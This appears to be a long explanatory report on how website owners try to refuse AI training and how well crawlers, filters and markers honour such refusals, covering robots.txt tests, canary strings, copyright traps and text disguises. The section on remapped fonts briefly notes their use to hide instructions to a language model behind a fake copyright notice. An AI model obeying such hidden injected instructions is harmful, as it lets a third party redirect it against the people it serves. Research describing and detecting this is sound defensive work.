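The true number is probably higher. Lawenda searched for plain-language statements only in the comments of robots.txt and in llms.txt and ai.txt, two files that some owners write for AI software. A separate search covered terms pages on samples of 8,000 sites per country. Neither search would have found a sentence in Ada's footer, a caption or a badge, so nobody knows how common those are. The result for terms pages is more certain. Even in Germany, where two-thirds of sites link to a page of terms or legal notices, counting refusals that appear only on those pages would increase the number of opt-outs by about 5%, and by 12% at most.

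Platforms and hosting companies, rather than site owners, set 15% to 78% of machine-readable opt-outs by default, depending on the country. The Czech figure is the highest, mainly because of Shoptet, which runs online shops for merchants. Between August and September 2026, Shoptet began adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search and disallows AI training unless the merchant changes the setting. About 60% of its Czech shops had the line. Where owners have to turn on an opt-out themselves, as with Cloudflare and Squarespace, at most 2.1% of a vendor's sites had one.

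If Ada sold her pots through Shoptet, her shop would probably refuse AI training by default. Lawenda notes that it is legally unsettled whether such a default counts as the rightholder's own decision. Developers still have a good practical reason to respect it, because one rule in a crawler's software handles thousands of shops. A search of a million Polish sites for refusals in their terms would find about 920, each worded differently. Few developers will think a detector for these is worth writing, so the rarity that may have protected munged addresses is a disadvantage for written refusals.

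Lawenda's overall rates are also too low, because Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt and so rarely records a site that blocks it. To estimate the error, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, which publishes a complete list. Of the sites Common Crawl had listed, 2.94% opted out of AI training, compared with 4.78% of the sites it had not. Common Crawl's list missed about a third of the country's opt-outs. Nearly all of the difference came from sites that block Common Crawl by name, so it is not evidence that written refusals are more common among the missing sites.

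### Where a notice gets separated from the work

Suppose Ada puts her refusal in the footer below her essay about glazes. The page's source might look like this:

```
<nav>Home | Shop | Essays</nav>
<article>
  <h1>Why celadon crackles</h1>
  <p>As it cools, the glaze shrinks more than the clay.</p>
</article>
<footer>Please do not train AI on my essays. Terms of use</footer>
```

After text extraction, the developer's file would probably contain only this:

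```
Why celadon crackles
As it cools, the glaze shrinks more than the clay.
```

The file doesn't show that Ada ever refused. Her terms of use are on a separate page, and even if that page enters the dataset, nothing links it to the essay.

Some filters delete notices that extraction has kept. Google researchers built C4, a dataset many developers still use, from an April 2019 crawl. To remove boilerplate, they deleted every line that contained "terms of use", "privacy policy" or a similar phrase. This rule would also delete "Please do not train AI on this essay (see my terms of use)" from the middle of Ada's text.

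A plain sentence inside the essay has a better chance. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tested how well marker strings on web pages survive the processing that comes before an AI agent reads them. Ordinary extraction software kept nearly all the best-placed visible strings. When a language model did the extraction, each of those strings still got through more than 60% of the time. The experiment concerned agents, not training data, but the extraction step is similar, and the results suggest that a notice's position matters a great deal.

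The next step is deduplication. Developers mostly compare whole pages and delete near-identical ones, which leaves a sentence within an essay intact. Some also look for passages that recur on different pages. If Ada ends all 40 of her essays with the same paragraph, a program that compares paragraphs may keep one copy and delete the other 39. Lawyers like a notice to have the same wording everywhere, which makes such a program more likely to delete it.

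The developer then splits the text into passages of a fixed length. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on passages of 2,048 tokens. The books in the experiment averaged 98,000 tokens, so a typical one would fill about 48 passages. A no-training line on the copyright page would appear in the first passage but not in the other 47.

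The refusal does not protect even the passage that contains it. Training adjusts the model to predict each token from the ones before it, and the words of a refusal are tokens like any others. A model trained on Ada's sentence may get slightly better at writing "Please do not train AI on my essays".

Images lose their notices sooner than text does, because LAION's dataset paired a link to each picture with a description, and a "No AI" badge next to a painting would at most have become a separate entry. A developer who wants to honour written notices therefore has to look for them on the original page, before extraction, and store the result with each text or picture. Anyone who starts from an already extracted dataset would have to go back to the websites.

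### Reading terms of use with a language model

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied 14,000 domains whose pages are in C4 and two similar datasets, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They collected archived copies of the sites' terms for each month from January 2016 to April 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the terms.

In one of their prompts, the researchers asked the model whether a document prohibited both scraping and AI use, only scraping, only AI use, either of them under certain conditions, or neither, and told it to quote the sentences that supported its answer. They compared its answers with their own labels for a set of documents, studied the refusals it had missed or wrongly reported, and revised the prompts until the average accuracy was at least 85%.

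"Consent in Crisis" found that terms of use restricted about 45% of the text in C4 (plus or minus some 15 percentage points), while robots.txt fully restricted only about 5%. Many sites prohibited crawling in their terms but had no matching rule in robots.txt. A developer who checks only robots.txt would miss most of the restrictions site owners have written.

Lawenda's study, which found that at most 0.092% of sites refuse AI training in their terms, used a narrower measure. It counted only refusals of AI training or text and data mining, so the stock photo agency's ban on "bots" in the Kneschke case might not have counted. Longpre and colleagues included bans on crawling that do not mention AI. They also weighted each site by the amount of text it contributed, so large news sites and forums, which often have long legal terms, dominate their figure. In their random sample of domains, where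 every site counts equally, the share with restrictive terms was 15.7%.

An accuracy of 85% is adequate for estimating a trend but poor for deciding which pages to use. That decision is also harder because explicit refusals are rare. Suppose a better classifier found every refusal and wrongly flagged just 1% of the other sites. Among a million sites with the Polish refusal rate, it would flag the 920 that had refused and almost 10,000 that had not, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

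Whether that matters depends on which error the developer wants to avoid. A developer that skipped every flagged site would lose about 1% of the sites and honor all 920 owners' requests. One that objects to losing any page would call the classifier useless. Searching for relevant words before running the classifier would remove many of the false alarms. When Lawenda scanned terms pages in roughly this way, the program flagged 59 pages, and a language model's labels confirmed 54 of them.

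Software has been able to read written refusals at scale since at least 2024, and the models of late 2026 should make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did. But Longpre and colleagues wrote that most crawlers do not follow terms of use in practice.

### A marker that developers wanted

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) defines a canary string as a unique sequence of characters that people can use to check whether a model was trained on a document. Canary strings also test whether developers filter out marked pages when doing so would help them. In 2022 a large group of researchers published BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. A model trained on the answers can score well by reproducing them, so the researchers put the same canary string, a long hexadecimal code, in every task. The files also include a plain-English statement that benchmark data should not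 be in training corpora.

The string is much easier to respect than Ada's footer. Nobody types it by accident, and a developer can find it with one line of code:

```
if canary in page_text: discard(page)
```

Developers also have their own reason to run that line, since they need to know how capable their models are. However, OpenAI admitted in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had inadvertently mixed portions of BIG-bench into the training data, and it left the benchmark out of its reported results. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) describes a later test in which the base version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both reproduced the string. GPT-4 also recalled large portions of the code for several of the 19 tasks tested, including one on simple arithmetic.

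Newer models can recite it too. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from November 2025, reports that Gemini 3 Pro recites it reliably and concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a follow-up, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 can recite it as well. The follow-up calls Anthropic's case more mysterious, because the company's public statements often strongly imply that it filters on canary strings.

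A model that can reproduce BIG-bench's canary string may not have seen any of the benchmark's questions, because it could have learned the string from blog posts about AI evaluation or from other benchmarks that borrowed it. This is quite plausible for Gemini, because Google chose not to filter on the string and instead removes text that contains the test questions. A page that quotes the string but none of the questions would pass that filter.

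People disagree about whether Google's method of matching content is better than searching for the canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Google's method lets through benchmarks that Google did not think of, a model's worked answers in a blog post, and a discussion among ornithologists of a test question about hummingbirds. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that matching content should catch the last two even if nobody had marked them, which a search for the string can't do. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* recommends using both methods.

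Google could ignore BIG-bench's canary string and still try to keep test questions out of its training data, because it also wanted them out. A developer that ignores Ada's sentence has no other reason to leave out her essay about glazes. She could paste the string into her page in the hope that some developers would discard the page, but Google would not, and if many people did this, other developers would have a reason to stop filtering on the string.

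*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, tries to use a canary string to detect whether its unpublished questions have leaked. The string is in a public repository and on every item of the unpublished set. If a model recites it, the developer may have crawled the repository. If the developer never had access to the repository, the string must have come from the unpublished set, which has therefore leaked. A leak would be hard to establish this way in practice, because a developer can seldom rule out that a public page entered its data through somebody else's dataset.

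A model's failure to recite the string would not prove that the developer had filtered it out either, because models memorise only some of their training data. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that memorisation depends heavily on how easily a model can work out the secret from the surrounding text. It also warns that recovering a canary establishes little about the other records in the training data.

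Some test makers now keep their questions secret instead of adding a marker to them. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners in which outside testers run confidential questions on a Gemini model inside a cryptographic "box". The developer cannot see the questions, so it cannot train later models on them. Secrecy protects a test better than any marker, but it would not suit Ada, who wants people to read her essay.

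### Hidden text as bait

Meeus and colleagues tried "copyright traps" on language models. These are passages of invented text that an author hides in a work and later looks for in a model. Map publishers used the same idea when they added a nonexistent street so that they could recognise a rival's copy. Like a honeypot address, a trap is meant to give the owner evidence that somebody collected the page. The owner does not use it to hide the work or refuse permission.

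The researchers put traps into 7,500 public-domain books, using a different one for each book. The traps were 25, 50 or 100 tokens long, and each book contained between one and 1,000 copies of its trap. The books then became part of the training data for CroissantLLM, a fairly small model that learned from three trillion tokens. To test for a trap, the researchers compared how well two models predicted it:

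```
score = loss of the tested model / loss of a reference model
```

The loss is high when a model predicts a text badly. An unusually low score therefore suggests that the tested model was trained on the trap. Meeus and colleagues also calculated scores for similar passages kept out of training. They report the result as an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen trap from the training data scores lower than a randomly chosen passage from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5.

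| Copies per book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Only the longest traps with the most copies worked reasonably well. Among the longest traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable text to about 0.8 for the least predictable. Without traps, two existing methods for detecting a book in the training data did barely better than guessing on this model. They had done much better on larger models, which tend to memorise more, so traps might need fewer copies in those models.

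A thousand copies of a 100-token trap come to 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the experiment. That much nonsense would make a novel unreadable, so the researchers suggest the method mainly for online publishers, who can spread the copies over many articles and hide them from visitors. Ada could put 25 copies in each of her 40 essays. A person who copied an essay from the screen would not pick up the hidden text, so a trap that turned up in a model would point to a program that had copied her page.

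Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible HTML element and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawler software that Common Crawl uses, retrieved it. That shows only that the trap reaches the raw download. Text extraction may still drop a hidden element, and deduplication of repeated passages would remove most of the copies. The researchers acknowledge the deduplication problem but argue that developers usually compare whole documents, because searching terabytes of text for repeated passages takes a lot of computation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes varying the wording of each copy so that a search for exact repeats does not find them.

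A bait address gives much clearer evidence than a trap, because one message to it is usually enough. With the best traps in the table, a passage the model had never seen would look more familiar than a real trap about one time in four. A publisher with hundreds of traps could combine the results into a convincing case, but Ada has one small website. She would also need the probability that the model assigns to each token of her trap, which a company selling access to a closed model does not have to reveal.

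## Tests of whether crawlers obey robots.txt

Robots.txt is easy for a crawler to find and read, while a refusal in a footer or on a terms page can get lost before any software looks for it. If crawlers ignore even robots.txt, they are unlikely to honor the sentence in Ada's footer. If they obey robots.txt, her sentence may still fail, but the reason would be that no software reads it.

Researchers have tested this since 2024, and their results depend heavily on why a crawler visits. AI companies fetch pages to train models, to build an index for AI search, and to answer a question that a user has just asked. The larger ones use a separate crawler name for each purpose, as Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, list:

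| Company | Training | AI search | A user's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

Ada could use these names to disallow GPTBot and still allow OAI-SearchBot, so that ChatGPT's search could send readers to her. A broader ban may reduce her traffic. According to PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

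### Crawlers for training and search

In an experiment published in 2025, Kim and colleagues tried three versions of robots.txt on their own servers and used the logs to follow 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Bots that collect data for search engine optimisation complied most, search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers were in between. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

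Part of the decline may not reflect operators' decisions, because a crawler that never reads robots.txt can comply with a lenient rule by accident. Suppose 40 of 100 crawlers obey the file and 60 never read it, but 30 of those 60 would not visit the one folder it closes anyway. Measured compliance would be 70%. If the owner then closed the whole site, it would fall to 40%, although no crawler had changed its behavior.

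A ban on the whole site is therefore a more informative test. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, set up two small websites with such bans. One disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other listed AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from pages they controlled and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers came without an invitation:

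| Purpose | Obeyed the ban | Did not obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent | Bytespider |
| AI search | Amazonbot, Applebot, OAI-SearchBot | None |
| A user's question | None | ChatGPT-User, on a single visit |

Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's parent company ByteDance, downloaded robots.txt and then took the pages that the file told it not to. ChatGPT-User never requested the file. Its visit puzzled the researchers because it is supposed to come only when a user asks for something, and they had not made any request.

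All three search crawlers in this test obeyed robots.txt, whereas Kim and colleagues found that AI search crawlers rarely checked it. The findings may be compatible, since Kim and colleagues observed many more bots and the three crawlers in this test belong to Amazon, Apple and OpenAI. Kim and colleagues could also attribute some apparent violations by otherwise obedient bots to other programs using those bots' names.

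Four of the five training crawlers that visited the test sites stayed out when robots.txt told them to, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Common Crawl's. Liu and colleagues had 24 names on their list, but three of these, such as Google-Extended, are only labels that site owners can put in robots.txt, and 12 of the other 21 crawlers never visited. Their absence doesn't show obedience, because an obedient crawler would still have had to request robots.txt. The sites also held only basic text and images, and a developer may be more tempted to ignore the file for a newspaper's archive.

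### Pages fetched for a user's question

If somebody asks ChatGPT to summarise Ada's essay, OpenAI's software may fetch the page on the spot. AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt covers such fetches. Anthropic promises that all its bots will respect the file. OpenAI says the rules may not apply, Perplexity says its user fetcher generally ignores them, and Meta says its user fetcher may bypass them.

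The case for an exemption is that the program acts like a browser, fetching one page because one person wants to read it, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, point out that a browser shows the page to the user, while an AI service hands it to software that rewrites it. They think this difference arguably brings the fetch under robots.txt. Their results give a second reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, all kept the pages they fetched and used them to answer other customers' questions, which a browser does not do.

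Behaviour also seems to have changed over time. In November 2024 Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to visit the sites with the bans. Both requested robots.txt first and then did not fetch the pages. OpenAI claimed in its documentation at the time that ChatGPT-User respected the file.

The researchers also tested apps that other companies built for ChatGPT. Among the 5,000 most popular, they identified 23 separate crawlers that could fetch a web page on request. One obeyed the ban, one tried to read robots.txt but had a bug, one usually skipped the file, and the remaining 20 never requested it. A user would see all of these apps inside ChatGPT, but Ada's rule for ChatGPT-User would not apply to the companies that run them.

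Chen and colleagues tested the services again between September and November 2026. They put a different code on each test page, added a label to the page's web address, and asked each service to report the code. The label let them recognise the resulting visit whatever name the crawler gave.

| Company | Name its fetcher gave | Requests per question (median) | Did it request robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|---|
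| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | Yes, within the hour before 99.9% of page requests |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | No |
| xAI | An ordinary browser on a Mac | 6 | None that the researchers could attribute to it |

The researchers conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. However, their test file allowed every crawler to visit every page, so the test could show which crawlers read the rules but not which would have broken a ban. The conclusion is still reasonable for OpenAI, because a crawler can hardly follow a file it has not read, unless another OpenAI crawler passes the rules on to it. The evidence about xAI is weaker. The researchers could not label the address of robots.txt itself, so they could not have recognised a request for it from xAI under a browser's name.

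The two ChatGPT results may differ because Liu and colleagues used the ChatGPT app, while the main tests by Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's interface for developers. A change of policy is more likely, because OpenAI also changed its documentation between the tests. A site owner who had relied on OpenAI's earlier statement would have lost that protection without editing anything.

PPC Land also reports TollBit's figure that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached pages that robots.txt disallowed. TollBit brokers paid licences between publishers and AI companies, so it has a commercial reason to publicise violations. The figure does not cover training crawlers.

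These fetches are not training, but Liu and colleagues note that a page fetched for a conversation could later enter a training set if the company trains on its users' conversations. Ada's ban on GPTBot would not prevent that.

### What a server log leaves out

A site owner who searched her log for "Grok" or "xAI" would probably find nothing, because xAI's fetcher identified itself as Safari or Chrome in the 2026 test. The network addresses wouldn't help her much either. xAI's requests came from more than a thousand networks, and when Chen and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand, only 38 belonged to hosting companies. Requests from the rest would have been hard to distinguish from those of people at home.

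Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found a way to identify crawlers that use false names, similar to Project Honey Pot's bait addresses. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave every visitor a slightly different version. On a site about a fictitious potter, for example, one crawler might get a page saying that she lives in New York and likes ice cream, and another a page saying that she lives in Los Angeles and likes pie. Two months later, they asked 22 chatbots about the sites. A chatbot that mentioned Los Angeles and pie had probably received the second crawler's data.

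One matching detail would be weak evidence. Each site had about 592 distinct visitors, and the smallest pool of possible details had 4,761 entries, so a wrong guess would match some visitor's version about 12% of the time. The researchers therefore required at least two details from the same visitor's version. For two guesses from that pool, the chance of an accidental match is roughly

```
592 × (1/4761)^2 ≈ 1 in 38,000
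```

Eighteen chatbots gave usable answers. Ten of them returned text that the sites had shown only to a search engine's crawler, often another company's. Claude, for example, returned text shown to Brave Search's crawler, an arrangement that was already public. Perplexity returned text shown to Google's crawler, an arrangement that was not public. Six chatbots returned text shown to visitors that claimed to be ordinary browsers. Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, appeared to rotate through a long list of browser names.

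A ban on ClaudeBot would therefore not keep Ada's essay out of Claude's search answers if Brave had indexed it. She would have to remove it from Brave's index as well. Some AI systems may not open a page at all. A study by the marketing company BuzzStream, described by PPC Land, suggests that they can take titles and short extracts directly from search results. Ada's log would then show a visit from a search engine, perhaps weeks old, and none from the AI company.

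Seiden and colleagues next added a complete ban to the robots.txt files of ten sites and took the other ten offline. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups. Only Duck.ai, the chatbot of the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped returning content from either group. The twelve may have ignored the ban or used copies collected before it. The test could not distinguish between these explanations because a returning crawler received the same details as on its first visit, so the details in an answer did not show when the copy was made. The researchers did not test sites that had a ban from the first day, which would have been a much better test of obedience.

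Their experiment does show that a ban comes too late for pages already collected. Counting visits in a log also understates how much a page is used. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic and xAI could give outdated answers from stored copies for a day or more after a page had changed, so one visit in Ada's log might lead to any number of answers.

The gap is widest for training. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a law paper, explains that robots.txt disallows only direct scraping, so a developer can still take Ada's essay from an archive such as Common Crawl's. Commercial data brokers can also supply the essay without making their collections public.

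Researchers can also test the models themselves instead of relying on logs. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, found models that had memorised text from domains whose robots.txt restricted AI crawlers. This is good evidence that restricted material enters training sets, but it does little to establish who broke which rule, because a developer may have collected the text before the restriction or copied it from another site that quoted it. None of these experiments took a page that had always banned crawlers and traced it from a crawler's visit to a trained model. The available evidence therefore supports the narrow conclusion that most of the large companies' named training crawlers stay away when robots.txt disallows them.

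### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

The best-known dispute about disguised crawlers began on 4 August 2025, when Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using them to evade bans. *Putting GenAI on Notice*, from April that year, had already cited Perplexity as the prominent example of an AI company ignoring robots.txt.

Cloudflare said customers had complained that Perplexity still visited their sites after they had banned it. To test this, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about the contents. Perplexity gave detailed answers. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests came from an undeclared crawler that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and changed its network addresses. It estimated that this crawler made three to six million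 requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under the name Perplexity-User. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped, consistent with what Liu and colleagues had seen nine months earlier.

Perplexity replied that its assistant fetched a page only when a user asked for it, and that Cloudflare was therefore wrong to call it a crawler. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it millions of requests from BrowserBase, a company that runs automated browsers for many customers. Perplexity put its own use of BrowserBase at fewer than 45,000 requests a day. A spokesman dismissed Cloudflare's post as a sales pitch.

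Cloudflare had a commercial interest in these findings. It offers tools that detect and block bots, and a month earlier it had launched a system that lets websites charge AI crawlers for access, with Cloudflare handling the payments. Reports of crawlers ignoring robots.txt make such products more attractive. This is a good reason for someone else to check the findings, particularly the traffic estimate, which depends on Cloudflare's private methods for recognising visitors.

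The test with new domains is harder to dismiss, because Perplexity could not have found those pages in a search index. Perplexity's argument about users also does not address part of the complaint. Even if fetching a page for a user is legitimate, that does not explain why Perplexity should send the request under a browser's name when it has its own name for such fetches. Site owners need to recognise these fetches to allow or refuse them.

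Later measurements don't resolve the dispute. In spring 2026, Seiden and colleagues found that Perplexity returned text that test sites had shown to its declared crawler and to Google's, but no text shown to visitors that identified themselves as browsers. Perplexity still returned content one week after the sites added a ban to robots.txt, but not after two weeks. However, the study covered only 20 sites, and Perplexity had no reason to disguise its crawler during the first two months, before the ban. Perplexity could also have changed its practice after the publicity.

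### Ziff Davis v OpenAI

Under EU law, a ban in robots.txt can remove a developer's right to copy without permission. In the United States, it was unclear for longer whether the file had any comparable force. *Putting GenAI on Notice* describes ignoring it as "not clearly illegal".

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, PCMag and other online magazines, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in April 2025. It also claimed that GPTBot had ignored its robots.txt files, in violation of section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That section forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. If it also covered robots.txt, a publisher could sue a company just because its crawler ignored the file, without having to show that the later training was unlawful.

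Under the statute, such a measure must, in its ordinary operation, require a visitor to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password requirement fits this definition because the server does not send the page without the password, but robots.txt does not fit because the server sends the page even to a crawler that has never opened the file.

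In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed this claim. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. Robots.txt restricts only the crawlers whose operators have decided to follow it, although the major crawlers have consulted it for decades. The standard, *RFC 9309*, also states that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

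The ruling means that violating robots.txt is not in itself circumvention. It did not decide whether OpenAI could lawfully copy the articles, and a publisher may still want to show that a developer knew of a refusal. Ignoring a sentence in Ada's footer is very unlikely to count as circumvention under the same definition, because the sentence obstructs a crawler even less than robots.txt does.

### Artists who cannot edit the file

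The main training crawlers follow robots.txt, but this helps only people who can use it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, about two-thirds of them professionals. Nearly all wanted some way to keep crawlers out, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of this group said they would probably use it, even though 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. One artist asked why companies undeterred by copyright would heed "a polite notice on a website".

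The tests suggest that the artists were too pessimistic about the large companies' training crawlers but roughly right about the apps that fetch pages for users. Their more immediate problem was controlling robots.txt. Of 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew about the file, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine had no access to it.

The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites. Over 78% were on eight hosting services, of which only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly. No artist in the sample had done so, and when the researchers tried it, they found the controls confusing. Squarespace offered a single switch that disallowed AI crawlers, but only 49 of the 293 artists who used Squarespace had turned it on.

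Like Kneschke, most of these artists cannot edit robots.txt, so some will go on using human-readable notices whatever the crawlers do. IPTC also keeps plain-language rights statements, along with robots.txt rules and firewalls, on the list of 13 recommended techniques it published in March 2026.

### Newer markers and the promises behind them

Robots.txt has no standard way to allow a page to be used for search but not for training, except by naming crawlers one at a time. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for another format, describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". Several organisations have tried to add terms that distinguish between the two uses.

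With Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in September 2025, a site owner can allow search and refuse training in one line of robots.txt:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

This line sets no preference for the third category, AI input, which means using a page to answer a question. Cloudflare can add such lines to the files it manages, so the format can spread quickly. But websites' use of the format does not oblige anyone to read it, and no large AI developer had promised to honour it when Cloudflare announced it.

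Really Simple Licensing, from the same month, goes further by letting the owner forbid training or set a price for it in a licence file. Ada could use it to offer developers her essays for a fee, which she couldn't do with an ordinary "Disallow". Publishers and websites such as Reddit and Yahoo supported it at its launch, but no major AI company had agreed to follow the licences or pay, so a listed price worked as a refusal at best.

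The IETF's working group on AI preferences is trying to produce a vendor-neutral vocabulary. Its drafts let an owner attach a preference to pages through robots.txt or send it in the HTTP header that accompanies each page. Seiden and colleagues described the work as still in progress in May 2026, and in November Advocate General Szpunar expected uniform standards to come. Developers have no final version to implement yet, but signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have already promised to respect one once the IETF adopts it.

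The strongest current promise is from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which said they would support the shared training signal of October 2026. The group does not include ByteDance, whose crawler failed the simplest test, or xAI, whose fetcher does not identify itself.

Compliance with these markers will also be harder to test than compliance with a ban on crawling. If GPTBot requests a page covered by a "Disallow" rule, the site owner can see the violation in the server log. But if Ada publishes `ai-train=no`, her log can look the same whether a developer removes her essay before training or keeps it.

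## Disguising or gating the content itself

Unlike a refusal such as `ai-train=no`, munging does not require Ada to trust the developer. The closest equivalent for an essay is to alter it so that people can read it but the software that prepares training data cannot. Ada could also put the essay behind a gate so that crawlers never receive it.

### One sentence in three disguises

On the forum network Lemmy, a user called Ŝan writes the old letter thorn ("þ") in place of "th". In a thread Havatra started about the habit, Ŝan explained that "Þe goal is to inject variance into þe stochastic model". If enough such comments enter training data, a model might become very slightly more likely to write thorns. This is sabotage rather than concealment, because it works only if developers collect the comments.

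Other swaps are invisible to visitors. The Cyrillic alphabet has letters that look just like the Latin a, e and o but have different character codes, the numbers that computers store in place of letters. If a page spells "glaze" with these look-alikes, a program that searches for the word in Latin letters will not find it.

A remapped font can disguise every letter. Each font file has a table that links character codes to glyphs, the shapes that appear on the screen. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) explains how to edit this table so that the code for one letter displays the glyph of another. The computer finds the number of a glyph by adding an offset to the character code. Suppose the offset in an ordinary font is −29. The codes for T and U are 84 and 85:

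```
ordinary font:   T: 84 - 29 = glyph 55
                 U: 85 - 29 = glyph 56
altered font:    U: 85 - 30 = glyph 55
```

With the altered font, a stored U appears on screen as a T. Ada could store each letter of her essay as the next one in the alphabet, and the font would display the original. The offset would be −30 for b to z, and −4 for a, which has to appear as z.

Most research on remapped fonts has been about attacks. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), for example, uses one to hide instructions to a language model behind what looks like a copyright notice. Ada would do the reverse, storing gibberish that the font displays as a readable essay.

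Applied to one sentence from her essay, the three disguises look like this:

| Disguise | What a visitor sees | What a crawler stores | What restores the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn for "th" | Þe glaze shrinks more þan þe clay. | Þe glaze shrinks more þan þe clay. | Find and replace |
| Cyrillic a, e and o | The glaze shrinks more than the clay. | Th? gl?z? shrinks m?r? th?n th? cl?y. (a Cyrillic letter at each "?") | A list of look-alike letters |
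| Remapped font | The glaze shrinks more than the clay. | Uif hmbaf tisjolt npsf uibo uif dmbz. | The font's table, text recognition or solving the cipher |

### Repairing the text or throwing it away

Another user in Havatra's thread pointed out that a developer could remove the thorns with a simple find and replace:

```
text = text.replace("Þ", "Th").replace("þ", "th")
```

Ŝan doubted that developers correct their data like this, because doing so would make it less valuable. The line would damage Icelandic pages, where thorn is an ordinary letter, but a developer could run it only on English ones. The correction may also be unnecessary, because the spelling probably doesn't prevent a model from learning from the comments. Havatra asked a chatbot to write with thorns and reported that it did so flawlessly.

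Look-alike letters are slightly harder to undo. Many text-processing programs apply Unicode normalization, which converts variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones. Normalization leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged because it belongs to another alphabet. To convert it, a developer would need a separate list of look-alikes, such as the one the Unicode Consortium publishes. Normalization doesn't undo a remapped font either, because "Uif hmbaf" already consists of ordinary letters.

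Language models can also repair such text, though not always. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to protect homework questions with look-alike characters. Most popular models recognised most of the substitutes, but the researchers found some that the models did not, including one for the digit 7. A model can usually infer an unreadable letter in an essay from the letters around it, but it can't infer a digit in a mathematics problem from the other digits, so a single unreadable digit can ruin the problem.

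A developer can detect altered text without repairing it. A language model's tokenizer often keeps a common word as a single token but splits an oddly spelled one into several. *Broken-Token* (2025) filters out disguised prompts by measuring the average number of characters per token, which is lower in oddly spelled text. The same measure would probably flag Ada's essay if she had shifted all its letters.

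If the developer then discarded the essay, Ada would have what she wanted. A disguise therefore only has to be more trouble to break than one essay is worth. "Uif hmbaf tisjolt" might not pass a filter for English. The thorns change the text so little that it would probably pass as English and go into the dataset. Nobody seems to have published a test of remapped fonts against a real training pipeline, so this is a guess based on how filters work.

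The font gives no protection against a developer who wants the text. Visitors' browsers have to download the font, so a crawler can download it too and compare its glyphs with those of an ordinary font. The shifted alphabet is also a simple cipher, and a developer would soon work out that "uif" means "the". Ada could use a different mapping for each paragraph, but a program could still open the page in a browser, take a screenshot and run text recognition on it. That would defeat all the invisible disguises, because the screenshot shows only what a visitor sees.

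*TRACE* (2026), a method for hiding ownership marks in the characters of a document, leaves text recognition out of its tests because the conversion eliminates the characters that carried the mark. *TRACE* adds that text recognition can't reproduce artistic or handwritten fonts faithfully, but a developer who wants Ada's words doesn't need her lettering.

### Text as a damaged picture

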